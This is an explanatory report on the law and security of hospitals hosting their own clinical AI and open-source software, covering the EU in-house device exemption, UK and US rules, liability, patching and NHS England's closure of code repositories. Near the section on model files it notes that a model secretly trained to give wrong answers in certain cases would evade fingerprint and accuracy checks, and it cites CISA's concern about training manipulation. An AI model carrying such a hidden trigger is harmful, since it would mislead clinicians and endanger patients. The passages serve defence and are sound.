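| Installs it unchanged and plans surgery with the results | The hospital is the manufacturer of an in-house device |
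| Retrains it on local scans and plans surgery with the results | The same |
| Buys a CE-marked product containing the model and follows the instructions | The vendor is the manufacturer and the hospital a user |
| Adopts that product for a purpose outside the instructions | The hospital is the manufacturer of an in-house device |
| Gives its own clinical version to a separately owned clinic | No exemption; the hospital needs a CE mark |

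The fifth row concerns decisions by the institution. If an individual radiologist uses a CE-marked product outside its instructions, MDCG leaves the matter to national rules.

### The EU's in-house exemption

According to *EU Rethinks How to Regulate AI in Medical Devices*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions falls into risk class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). A company selling such software needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices, before it can apply the CE mark. A hospital needs neither the assessment nor the mark if it meets the conditions of Article 5(5), which has applied in full since 26 May 2021. The hospital must still satisfy the relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I, which cover risk management, design and the information that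 users need.

| Condition | What it means for a self-hosted model |
|---|---|
| Use within the institution | Staff may use it remotely, but patients can't use it as an app at home |
| No transfer | The hospital may not pass the device to another legal entity |
| No industrial scale | The hospital makes only what its own patients need |
| No equivalent on the market | The hospital documents why no CE-marked product meets the need well enough |
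| Quality management system | Written procedures govern design, testing, use and correction |
| Documentation | A file describes how the hospital made the device, its purpose and its performance |
| Public declaration | The hospital publishes its name, the device and a statement on Annex I |
| Follow-up | Staff review clinical experience, correct faults and answer the authorities' questions |

The market condition rules out many of the financial arguments for hosting. MDCG states that Article 5(5) does not cover devices that a hospital makes purely for economic reasons, without a clinical one. An EU hospital therefore can't host an uncertified diagnostic model just because a vendor charges $300 a month per user. It needs a clinical reason first, and only then does the cost comparison matter. (A hospital that hosts software with no medical purpose, or a CE-marked product on its own server,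 doesn't need the exemption.)

MDCG gives the example of a hospital that treats children when the marketed products are meant only for adults. Better performance can also count. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the proprietary product found 88 of 100 embolisms and the open tool found 80. If the proprietary product had a CE mark, those figures would not justify using the open tool. If the figures were reversed, they would give the hospital some justification, but it would still have to explain why its patients needed the extra sensitivity, and a sample of 100 embolisms would be weak evidence.

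The hospital has to search the market for an equivalent product before it first makes the device, and keep checking afterwards. The search covers CE-marked products available in the hospital's own country. MDCG suggests looking for them through EUDAMED, the EU's device database, and through manufacturers, distributors and conferences. If an equivalent appears later, the original justification remains valid for the period when it was written, but the hospital must review it. Once a marketed product is at least as good and meets the patients' needs, the hospital should begin to switch, though MDCG sets no deadline for finishing.

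Neither the MDR nor MDCG defines industrial scale. MDCG would weigh the volume of production, the commercial aspects and the manufacturing process case by case. It adds that a laboratory's tests don't automatically count as industrial production because it analyses many samples. By the same reasoning, a hospital could presumably run one model on every scan it takes. Member states can also restrict particular kinds of in-house device, and some may require hospitals to notify them or report incidents, so hospitals need to check national law too.

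### Publishing code when devices can't change hands

Open-source development depends on sharing code, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on transfer. A hospital that retrains an open model to find fractures in children may want to publish the new version, and other hospitals may want to use it. It isn't clear whether publishing the code and weights would count as transferring the device.

MDCG doesn't mention source code, but it says hospitals may share written protocols, on paper or in digital form, because a protocol is not a device even if it describes how to make one. Source code is arguably also a set of instructions, in which case each hospital that follows them manufactures its own device and must meet Article 5(5) itself. This argument is weaker for a container that includes the trained weights and runs as soon as somebody installs it, because the recipient has nothing left to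 make. Publishing for research without clinical claims, as Basel does, is probably safer than offering other hospitals a finished clinical tool. Sending a bug fix to a general project such as OHIF is safer still, because the fix has no medical purpose of its own.

MDCG accepts that a hospital may send other institutions results from an in-house device. For example, a small hospital could send a scan to a university hospital, whose staff would run the model, read the output and return a report. Giving the small hospital a login to run the model itself would be much riskier, because MDCG allows remote use only if the software isn't made available to another legal entity.

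National law determines what counts as one entity. MDCG notes that several hospitals can belong to a single legal entity if they share an organisational number, quality system and strategy, while one hospital building can house several entities. When small hospitals share the cost of hosting, the same central service could therefore be lawful for one group and unlawful for another that differs only in its legal structure.

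### The proposed reform

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing both the transfer ban and the market condition. A hospital could transfer an in-house device to another hospital if it could justify this on grounds of public health, patient safety or patient health, or to deal with a public health emergency. Both hospitals would have to keep the device traceable, and the recipient would report any incident to the hospital that supplied it.

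A hospital could also keep making and using its device for up to 10 years after it becomes aware that a product on the market can meet its patients' needs. The date of its last market search could therefore become important evidence of when that period began. The Commission would drop the market condition for laboratory tests.

Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, expect these changes to help hospitals, partly because a guaranteed period of use makes investment in their own tools easier to justify. But they doubt the safeguards would work for software. Every medical device serves patient health, so that ground for transfer would exclude very little, and a developer can add or change a feature and then say that no equivalent exists.

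Freyer and colleagues also warn that AI could stay in routine use for years without the scrutiny that commercial products receive from a notified body. Companies might even reach patients by supplying software that a hospital puts into service under its own quality system. These are predictions, and one of the five authors works for Philips, which sells medical devices. Even so, the objection about patient health is persuasive from the wording alone.

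The reform is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The committee's draft report had also proposed applying Annex I more proportionately to in-house devices and ending the public declaration. Freyer and colleagues criticise ending the declaration because it would reduce transparency.

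On 25 November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, must also agree, because the two institutions decide on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). Until both agree, a hospital that sends its device to another legal entity falls outside the exemption, whatever its reason.

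### One hospital's quality system

*Applying and validating a quality management system for in-house developed medical software* (Lagerburg, van den Boorn and colleagues, 2025) describes what the quality condition involved for a prediction model that OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, built and ran inside Epic. Before the MDR, EU law didn't regulate in-house development. OLVG had since set up a quality system based on ISO 13485, a standard for medical device makers, but had used it only for physical products such as 3D-printed surgical guides. The paper reports how well the system suited software.

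The team of one data scientist, two doctors, a technical physician and two medical physicists reviewed 32 elements of the system and found that 22 applied. Packaging and sterilisation, for example, do not apply to software. The data scientists already kept structured records of their work, which fully covered 32% of the applicable elements and partly covered another 23%. They had nothing for the remaining 45%, which included the design criteria, risk analyses, user training and declaration of conformity.

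Lagerburg and colleagues conclude that a hospital can do this without too much effort if its developers already work in a structured way. That may be true, but their percentages count documents rather than hours. OLVG also had the advantage of a working quality system and medical physicists who knew how to use it. The model was frozen, so nobody had to validate a system that kept learning, and Epic's standard arrangements covered the engineers' training and the handover to users. A hospital that runs an open model on its own server would have to document more of this itself.

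An outside expert then audited the system and considered the model's technical file a good basis, but questioned the software validation because the team had not used the software standards IEC 62304 and EN 82304. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* (Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues, 2026) also lists IEC 62304 among the standards relevant to the MDR, along with ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62366-1 for usability. A hospital starting now could avoid some rework by adopting these standards from the start.

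Open models also make it harder to explain in the file how the hospital controls its suppliers, as MDCG expects. The supplier of an open model may be a university team or an AI laboratory that has no contract with the hospital and may not publish its training data. The hospital can't demand assurances from it, so the file has to rely more on the hospital's own tests and on a fixed, recorded version of the model.

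Employment law can apply too. Schönfelder and colleagues note that staff representatives in Germany have a right to take part in decisions about systems that monitor behaviour or performance. An audit log that records which clinician overrode which alert might well count as such a system.

### Great Britain

Hospitals in England, Scotland and Wales face fewer conditions, but the exemption for software has a weaker legal basis. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 exempt only in-house laboratory tests. The MHRA nevertheless accepts a long-standing practice of extending the exemption to all devices, including software, and says it intends to put this into law. For now, a British hospital that builds its own diagnostic model relies on the regulator's guidance, last updated in January 2026.

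The MHRA requires the hospital to use the device on its own premises or in the immediate vicinity, and not to transfer it to another legal entity. It also expects hospitals to follow its leading practice guidelines. Neither condition of use requires a hospital to show that the market offers no equivalent, so a British hospital may have more freedom than an EU one to host a model for reasons of cost.

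The transfer rule is as strict as the EU's. It covers sales, loans, hire, leases and gifts, so it applies even when the software is free. Each NHS trust is a separate legal entity, so one trust can't give its clinical tool to another under the exemption. The MHRA is exploring changes that would allow some transfers and some use in patients' homes.

A hospital that only configures a product as the manufacturer intended remains a user. A hospital that makes its own device may hire a company to build part of it, provided that the hospital keeps enough control over the work, for example through audits and a duty to report changes. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported that the MHRA asked in an August 2025 consultation whether anyone was using the exemption to make devices on an industrial scale. The MHRA described this as mass production or operation, typically with automation and repeatable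 processes. If it made this description a legal test, a model that automatically scores every inpatient could meet it.

### The United States

US law has no close counterpart to Article 5(5), but section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, whoever develops it. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as the text of a patient's record, and support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

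An imaging model does not meet the first condition of the exclusion, so TotalSegmentator would be a medical device once a US hospital used it to plan surgery. The polyp follow-up system has a much stronger claim to the exclusion because it works from written reports and applies guideline rules that a doctor can check. A sepsis score that gives a number without the reasons for it would have a weaker claim.

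If the software is a device, a hospital that made it has to consider a different exemption. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. This fits a doctor who adapts an instrument, but it is debatable whether it fits a health system that runs one model across 20 hospitals. The FDA's guidance on decision support isn't binding and has changed, so a hospital should work from the current version.

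### The EU AI Act

An EU hospital also has to consider the AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, and Hogan Lovells expects that to be true of most AI-based devices. The Commission has proposed putting medical software in the lowest device class by default, which would take some tools out of the high-risk group. But Freyer and colleagues think the detailed rules would move most of these tools back up to class IIa.

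The EU AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm COBALT, and to a separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Cooley, another law firm, reports that the EU postponed both dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. Many published guides still give the old dates. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, told hospitals to prepare for August 2026, and Hogan Lovells gave August 2027 for medical devices.

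The duties themselves may also change. The Commission had proposed taking medical devices out of most of the AI Act, but Parliament and the Council agreed a narrower change in the Omnibus. The Commission may now limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already protects people equally well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary rules. A hospital buying a tool in early 2027 will therefore sign the contract before it knows exactly which duties will apply.

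A hospital that buys a high-risk tool is a deployer under the Act. Dennstädt and colleagues explain that a deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and keep its logs. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues also say that deployers must assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights, but Article 27 of the Act requires this only for uses on the Annex III list. In an EU survey they cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

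A hospital that develops a high-risk system and puts it into service for its own use is a provider, with much heavier duties of design, documentation and assessment. In-house devices may avoid these duties, because the high-risk label depends on assessment by a notified body, and a device that meets Article 5(5) doesn't need that assessment. This reading follows from the wording of the two laws, but a hospital should confirm it with its national authority. An emergency triage tool would still be high-risk, because Annex III lists emergency triage separately.

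The AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless somebody places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or their use falls under the Act's bans or transparency rules. A researcher who publishes an imaging model can usually rely on this exemption. It ends when a hospital puts the model into service for a high-risk use, and the hospital takes on the resulting duties.

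### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected products sold in the EU. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act excludes products that fall under the MDR, because device law has its own security requirements. It therefore affects hospitals mainly through the ordinary software around a clinical model, such as databases and operating systems.

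The Act's duties fall on those who supply products commercially, so a hospital doesn't become a manufacturer merely by using one. The Act also doesn't cover developers who share free software without commercial activity. Foundations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards". They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face fines. The PyTorch Foundation seems likely to qualify as a steward.

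Hospitals may benefit from the Act's requirement that companies report any vulnerability they find in an open component of their products to the component's maintainers. Maintainers of projects that many companies build on should therefore hear about more faults, while a small tool that only hospitals use will gain little. Hospitals still have to install the resulting updates.

### Who answers for harm

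The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The claimant must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, although a court can presume some of this when the technical evidence is excessively difficult to obtain or explain. A product is defective if it is less safe than people were entitled to expect. A missed diagnosis doesn't prove a defect, since no tool finds every case.

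The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, it is liable for defects in the whole product, including the open-source parts. A patient harmed by a purchased tool can therefore claim against the vendor even if the defect was in a volunteer's code.

Hospitals can count as manufacturers too. The directive includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A public hospital may not escape liability by arguing that its work isn't commercial. The Court of Justice rejected a similar defence in *Veedfald* (2001), under the previous directive, holding that public funding did not exempt a Danish local authority from liability. One of the authority's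 hospitals had made a defective fluid, and a donated kidney became unusable when another of its hospitals flushed it with the fluid. A court could reason in the same way about a model that a hospital built, but that remains to be tested.

The law is least certain when a hospital hosts an open tool unchanged. Device law can make the hospital the manufacturer because it chose the medical purpose, but under the Product Liability Directive the hospital may not have "developed" anything. The original developer may also be exempt, in which case an injured patient would have to prove negligence by the hospital or its staff under national law.

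| | Bought and used as instructed | Open tool hosted unchanged for care | Modified by the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer under device law | Vendor | Hospital | Hospital |
| EU liability without proof of negligence | Vendor | Unclear | Probably the hospital, if the change is substantial |
| What the hospital could be negligent in | Choosing, overseeing and using the tool | The same, plus testing and upkeep | The same, plus the change itself |
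| Whom the hospital can recover money from | The vendor, within the contract's limits | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |

The first column also covers a CE-marked product that runs on the hospital's own server, since hosting alone doesn't change who made it. The second and third columns assume the open tool has no CE mark for the purpose in question. The first two rows describe EU law. The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, and US product liability is mostly governed by state law.

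Suppose a tool misses an embolism, the radiologist trusts it and the patient dies. If the hospital bought the tool, the family can sue the hospital for negligence and the vendor for a defect, and the hospital can try to recover part of the cost from the vendor. If the hospital hosts an open model, the family will probably sue only the hospital. The "as is" clause in the licence doesn't bind the family, but it may well prevent the hospital from recovering anything from the developer. With MedGemma, the hospital could even have to pay Google, because Google's terms require users to cover the company's losses.

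The hospital's main evidence that it took reasonable care is its quality file, which holds its local test results, its risk analysis and a record of who approved the tool. Before any clinician sees the tool's output, the hospital should also ask its insurer whether its policy covers the hospital as a software manufacturer as well as a care provider.

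## Keeping self-hosted software secure

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker could use to read or change data or to stop a system working. Vendors find and fix most of the vulnerabilities in the tools they host. A hospital that hosts its own tools has to watch for reported vulnerabilities, work out which of its systems contain them and install the fixes, if the upstream project still has maintainers to write them.

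### From discovery to installation

A researcher who finds a fault usually reports it privately to the maintainers, which gives them time to fix it before attackers learn of it. The maintainers then release a corrected version and publish a notice. The fault gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared public catalogue, and usually a severity score out of 10. Vulnerability databases copy the notice, where the hospital's scanning software can find it. The hospital checks its inventory for the affected component, tests the new version and installs it.

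The hospital has been at risk since it installed the faulty version. The risk rises when the notice is published, because attackers can read it too. After that, the hospital stays exposed for longer if it delays installing the fix. The times below are assumptions for a fault whose notice and fix are published on the same day.

| Step | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the announcement | 1 day | 7 days |
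| Finds the affected systems | 1 day | 14 days |
| Tests the new version | 5 days | 5 days |
| Installs it | 2 days | 14 days |
| Exposure after publication | 9 days | 40 days |

Hospital B takes 31 days longer because nobody watches for notices, staff search for the component by hand, and the update waits for a monthly maintenance slot. Neither hospital should save time by skipping the tests, because a security update can change a tool's output. For example, version 1.5.1 of the imaging toolkit MONAI combined security fixes with support for a newer version of PyTorch. Kadoury and colleagues had seen one model give inconsistent results under different PyTorch versions.

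Hospital B's 40 days are also becoming more dangerous. In May 2026, the British government told public bodies in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* to assume that attackers with AI will need less time to exploit a fault after it is discovered. It advised them to set deadlines for installing patches and to automate as much of the work as they can.

When the notice of a flaw comes out before the fix, the hospital can still switch off the affected feature, stop loading files from outside or disconnect the machine from the rest of the network. In the example, Hospital A could do this on day 2, but Hospital B wouldn't know which machines to isolate until day 21. According to Help Net Security, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, also advises federal agencies to be ready to contribute a fix themselves if an open project hasn't released one. Few hospitals could do that for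 an imaging toolkit.

### Finding affected systems with an SBOM

A software bill of materials (SBOM) turns the second step into a search. In September 2025, OSV, a public database of faults in open-source software, published a notice about MONAI. OSV's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) covers every version up to and including 1.5.0. A hospital with an SBOM for each tool can look for "MONAI" and compare the version numbers. In an imaginary hospital the result might be:

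| Tool | MONAI version in its SBOM | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI model, in a container | 1.5.0 | Affected |
| Researchers' workstation | 1.3.0 | Affected |
| Note-drafting tool | None | Not affected |
| Purchased fracture detector | The vendor supplied no SBOM | Unknown until the vendor answers |

Staff relying on memory to find where MONAI is used would probably remember the MRI model but forget the workstation, which may hold just as many scans. They might also overlook the fracture detector, which could contain MONAI because the Apache licence lets companies build closed-source products on it.

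An SBOM shows that a component is present, but someone still has to find out whether the tool uses the faulty part. The hospital also needs a new SBOM after every update, or it will be checking outdated versions. Vulnerability databases can also mislead a person who reads only the description. In February 2026, NVD's *CVE-2025-58757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's database, still had the original wording that no fixed version was known, although Project MONAI had addressed the fault in version 1.5.1. OSV kept the same wording but ended its list of affected versions at 1.5.0, so a scanner relying on that list would correctly clear 1.5.1. Staff should check the project's own release notes before deciding that no fix exists.

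Governments have encouraged software bills of materials (SBOMs) more than they have required them. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) notes that in June 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended an inventory of dependencies, which can take the form of an SBOM. US federal agencies may ask their software suppliers for one, but since January 2026 White House policy has not required them to do so. A hospital that wants an SBOM from a vendor should require one in the contract.

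Ordinary SBOMs were designed for code. An SBOM for an imaging server may list MONAI and PyTorch but omit the model, even though the hospital downloaded the weights from a different source. In May 2026, CISA and its partner agencies in the G7 countries published minimum contents for an AI SBOM, which add models, datasets, and their providers and licences. CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) describes the list as voluntary and likely to grow.

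Organisations rarely keep records of how they have altered a model since downloading it, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Cisco's toolkit compares two models' structure, tokenizer and weights to judge whether they share an origin. This could help a hospital left with an undocumented model by a departed researcher, though it would be easier to record the source, version and any retraining when downloading the model.

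### Why a model file can run code

Many model weight files can run code when they are opened. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects. The computer follows those instructions when it opens the file, so whoever wrote the file can include instructions of their own. These run with the same permissions as the program that opened the file, and on an imaging server that program can usually read patients' scans.

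MONAI's 2025 notices describe two faults of this kind. In OSV's *CVE-2025-58756*, one part of MONAI loaded weights safely, but other parts did not, including the code for loading checkpoints (saved copies of a model, often from another website). In CVE-2025-58757, a function automatically unpacked certain data entries without protection. Both faults scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The second score is based on an attacker who needs no account on the system but does need someone at the hospital to do something, such as load the file. The standard formula would have given 9.8 if no such action were needed.

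Neither fault had a fix when the notices came out. NVD labels the project's notice on CVE-2025-58757 as containing exploit information, so attackers had a description to work from before hospitals could install a fix. Version 1.5.1 later addressed both faults.

A related fault took longer to repair. The GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-89gg-p5r5-q6r4* (2026), dated 7 April, describes unsafe loading in another MONAI file and links to version 1.5.2. But the security firm SecureLayer7 found, in *MONAI algo_from_pickle() Unsafe Pickle Deserialization RCE (Incomplete Fix)*, that the notice had cited an unrelated repair by mistake and that nobody had changed the faulty file between July 2024 and the release of 1.5.2. A hospital that updated to 1.5.2 because of the notice would have believed itself safe until MONAI 1.6.0 came out in June. That version disables the unsafe functions unless an administrator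 turns them back on, and offers replacements that use JSON, a plain-text data format.

For the weights themselves, the best-known safer format is safetensors. It holds the numbers and a description of their layout, and has no means of carrying instructions to run. If a model comes in both formats, the hospital should take the safetensors version. If only a pickle file is available, PyTorch has a weights-only setting that rejects most other content. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-58756*, by a company that sells security software, recommends this setting along with isolation and restricted network access. Each precaution leaves something out:

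| Precaution | What it guards against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Code inside the weights file | Code supplied alongside the weights |
| Weights-only loading | Code inside an older PyTorch file | Parts of the program that load files another way |
| Checking the file's digital fingerprint | A file that somebody swapped or damaged after publication | A file that was malicious when published |
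| An isolated machine with no outside connection | Theft of data and spread to other systems | Damage on that machine |

Some language models need Python code from their publisher to run, and a hospital should review that code as it would any other program. It should also control automatic downloads. For example, it could let TotalSegmentator download its weights once on a test machine, check and store the files, and then block downloads on the clinical server.

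None of these measures would detect a model that someone had trained to give wrong answers in certain cases. The file would contain only numbers, the fingerprint would match, and the model might pass an ordinary accuracy test.

### What an AI analyser found in OpenEMR

AI also helps people find faults so that they can be repaired. OpenEMR is an open-source health record system that more than 100,000 providers use to hold records on over 200 million patients. AISLE (2026) announced in April that its AI analyser had found 39 vulnerabilities in the code, 38 of which received CVE numbers. The project's maintainers patched all of them. Only two of the 38 are rated critical in the announcement, both with the maximum score of 10, although its headline describes all 38 as critical.

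SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software* reports that most of the faults were missing or incorrect checks on what a user was allowed to do. The two critical ones could have let anyone with a login take over the database, steal records and run code on the server. Requiring a login offers limited protection because attackers can steal a clinic receptionist's password.

AISLE sells the analyser, so it has an interest in making the result sound alarming. The faults were real, since the maintainers accepted and fixed them. However, the announcement gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't compare the tool with human reviewers or rival products. OpenEMR's maintainers now use AISLE's product to check new code before release. Brady Miller, who leads the OpenEMR Foundation, says it catches vulnerabilities before they reach users.

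The findings can support arguments both for and against open source. Dozens of faults survived in code that had been public for years, which counts against the idea that open code is safe because anyone can read it. A catalogue cited by SecurityWeek lists a little over 200 OpenEMR vulnerabilities in the past decade, so this one review added nearly two years' worth at the average rate. But because the code was open, an outside company could examine the whole system and publish what it found. Outsiders rarely get to examine proprietary record systems, so nobody can say whether one of the same size has more faults or fewer.

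SecurityWeek found no public reports of anyone exploiting OpenEMR's vulnerabilities. It suggests that many sites keep the system behind a firewall or up to date, and that attackers more often enter healthcare organisations by other routes. However, attacks can also go unnoticed or unreported.

The patches protect only the sites that install them. OpenEMR is important in poorer countries, where a clinic may have nobody responsible for updates. The review may even have raised the risk to such a clinic for a while, because it published a list of faults that the clinic still has.

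### NHS England's withdrawal of its code

NHS England responded to AI-assisted attacks by making its code private. The Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, used the model to find vulnerabilities in open-source software that the NHS uses. The lab's director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, alerted NHS England, according to the health management trade journal HSJ (2026). On 29 April 2026, NHS England told staff to make all code repositories private by default from 11 May. Teams had until 6 May to request exceptions, and NHS England's engineering board had to approve each one.

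Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes NHS England's instruction restricting public repositories, which said they "materially increase the risk of unintended disclosure" of code, design decisions and configuration because AI models can absorb and reason about large amounts of code. NHS England described the restriction as temporary while it assessed the new models. NHS England may also have had older motives. Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* cites a source who said NHS England removed the pages in December 2025 because it had security concerns and doubted its capacity to maintain open-source software. NHS England called the removal a routine clean-up.

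There is a reasonable case for a pause. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. An organisation with thousands of repositories might want time to search its own code before attackers do. Saif Abed, who advises health organisations on cybersecurity, called the closure "a sensible temporary step", but said he expected NHS England to publish a threat assessment and a funded plan.

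Critics mainly argue that it is too late to close the code. In *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026), Terence Eden, former head of open technology at NHSX, the health service's digital unit, argues that other people have already copied the code and that AI tools can analyse closed software too. He adds that most of the repositories hold datasets, guidance, research tools and similar material that could hardly cause a security incident. He cites the NHS's Covid contact-tracing app, which millions of people installed. Its code was public from launch, and Eden says this caused no security incidents.

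Harbuz, whose warning had prompted the instruction, also said that restricting access "will not improve security". He said the vulnerabilities were not unique to the NHS. If they were in components that other organisations publish and use, closing the NHS's repositories couldn't hide them. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for publicly funded software to be open, adds in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) that closure keeps out independent experts who might have reported faults.

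On 14 May, the Government Digital Service and the UK's science and technology department published guidance on AI and open code. It advises public bodies to keep code open by default, though it doesn't name NHS England. A body that wants to close some of its code should write a short threat model that identifies the attacker, what the published code would add to their capabilities and how harm would follow. The body should also keep the exception narrow and review it periodically.

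The guidance agrees with NHS England that source code can modestly speed up an attacker's analysis and that AI may increase that advantage. But it treats unpatched faults, unsafe configuration and slow repairs as much larger risks. It also warns that private repositories can reduce the pressure to fix faults, and that code gets harder to reopen as teams stop preparing it for outside readers. Its judgement about relative risk is informed opinion more than measurement, because it rests on what the guidance calls user research and not on a count of attacks.

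Any public body that publishes code should also meet a minimum standard. Each repository needs a named owner, a contact for reporting faults, automatic scanning and agreed deadlines for serious repairs. It must not contain passwords or sensitive details such as internal network addresses. Under the guidance, if a team can't meet the standard, leaders should provide the staff or retire the system, because hiding the code would leave the faults in place. A hospital could apply the same standard to a private fork.

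NHS England has not changed course. Kimmich and John report that, by 17 May, estimates of how many repositories it had closed ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850. Johannes Näder of the FSFE counts at least 152 more that disappeared from their public addresses between the start of September and 23 November, across four NHS-related organisations (*Public code does not stay public by itself*, 2026). About a third of those organisations' repositories have disappeared since May. The missing repositories include code for vaccinations, screening and producing health statistics. These figures come from a campaign group, and some repositories may have moved rather than closed.

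Anyone can still read much of the withdrawn code. List (2026), in *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)*, describes a volunteer's archive of repositories that government bodies have removed from GitHub. She found mostly website code, statistical scripts and a few pieces of server software, which fits Eden's description.

Kimmich and John, whose paper sets out recommendations from the open-technology group OpenUK, argue that open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by only a few months, so attackers will soon have comparable tools without needing anyone's permission. Closing code to buy time would therefore help only if faults were repaired within those months. NHS England hasn't published a threat assessment or said how many faults it has fixed since April, so it is impossible to tell whether its closure achieved anything. Keeping new code private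 could still slow an attacker a little, but the case for hiding code that others have already archived is very weak.

The dispute has limited consequences for a hospital that only uses other people's open-source software, since the hospital can't make MONAI or OHIF private. It matters more to a hospital that has built on NHS England's code. That hospital can keep using its copy under the licence, but it no longer receives fixes and may have to maintain the copy itself.

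### US advice on open software and open models

CISA's 2026 guide for federal agencies describes open-source software as "no more or less risky than other software", as quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*. The difference, in CISA's view, is that agencies can examine open-source code themselves instead of relying only on a vendor's assurances. *Open Source Code Just as Secure as Proprietary Software* presents the guide partly as a response to Log4Shell and the XZ Utils incident. Log4Shell was a flaw, discovered in 2021, in a small logging component used in thousands of products. In the XZ Utils incident, someone who had gained a volunteer maintainer's trust put a backdoor into a widely used compression tool.

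CISA makes an exception for AI. It classes models with undisclosed training as proprietary software of incomplete provenance and wants stricter controls on them. If a hospital doesn't know how a model was trained, it can't rule out that somebody manipulated the model during training. Reading the code that runs the model wouldn't reveal this, because the model's behaviour comes from its weights.

The advice isn't legally binding on most hospitals, but they could follow it fairly easily. A hospital could run the model on a separate part of its network, give it access only to the records each task needs and block outside connections. It could also require a clinician's approval before the model places orders or changes records, since a tool that drafts text for a doctor to check can do less damage than one that acts by itself.

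CISA's classification doesn't give a hospital a reason to prefer a closed model. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training data either, so a hospital knows just as little about the model's origins. TotalSegmentator is easier to check because much of its training data is public.

Æva Black, who used to lead open-source work at CISA, praised the warning about running unverifiable open-weight models on sensitive networks. She also accused many proprietary vendors of using the current rise in software faults found by AI to spread fear about open source. Customers usually learn of faults in those vendors' own products only when the vendor discloses them or someone exploits them.

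### The risks of relying on a vendor

Vendor hosting removes much of the work in the first table. The vendor can install one fix for all its customers, perhaps within hours, which probably makes a small hospital safer if it would take 40 days to install the fix itself. But the hospital can't see whether the vendor has installed the fix, can't repair the fault itself if the vendor is slow, and may never learn that the fault existed. Before signing, the hospital should agree with the vendor on how quickly the vendor will repair serious faults and report breaches.

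Attackers can also get in through accounts held by vendors' staff. NHS England explains in its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request* (2026) that three engineers from Palantir, an American software company, have round-the-clock administrator access to one of its national data platforms. In June 2026, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had more limited access. NHS England says that it tightly controls all this access and remains responsible for the data. The arrangement is common, and a hospital that hires a firm to support its open-source server creates the same kind of account. It should keep a list of these accounts and close each one when the work ends.

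The best-known vendor breach was at Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes insurance claims and payments for much of the US health system. Criminals broke into its systems in February 2024, stole data and encrypted the systems. Hospitals and pharmacies across the country couldn't process claims normally for weeks, although nobody had broken into their own networks. UnitedHealth later estimated that the breach affected about 190 million people. By comparison, SecurityWeek reported that a breach at a single Tennessee hospital affected 337,000.

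UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the attackers used stolen login details on a remote-access service without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. The attack did not involve public source code, and a hospital that runs its own server without multi-factor authentication is open to the same attack. The breach did so much damage because so many organisations depended on one company.

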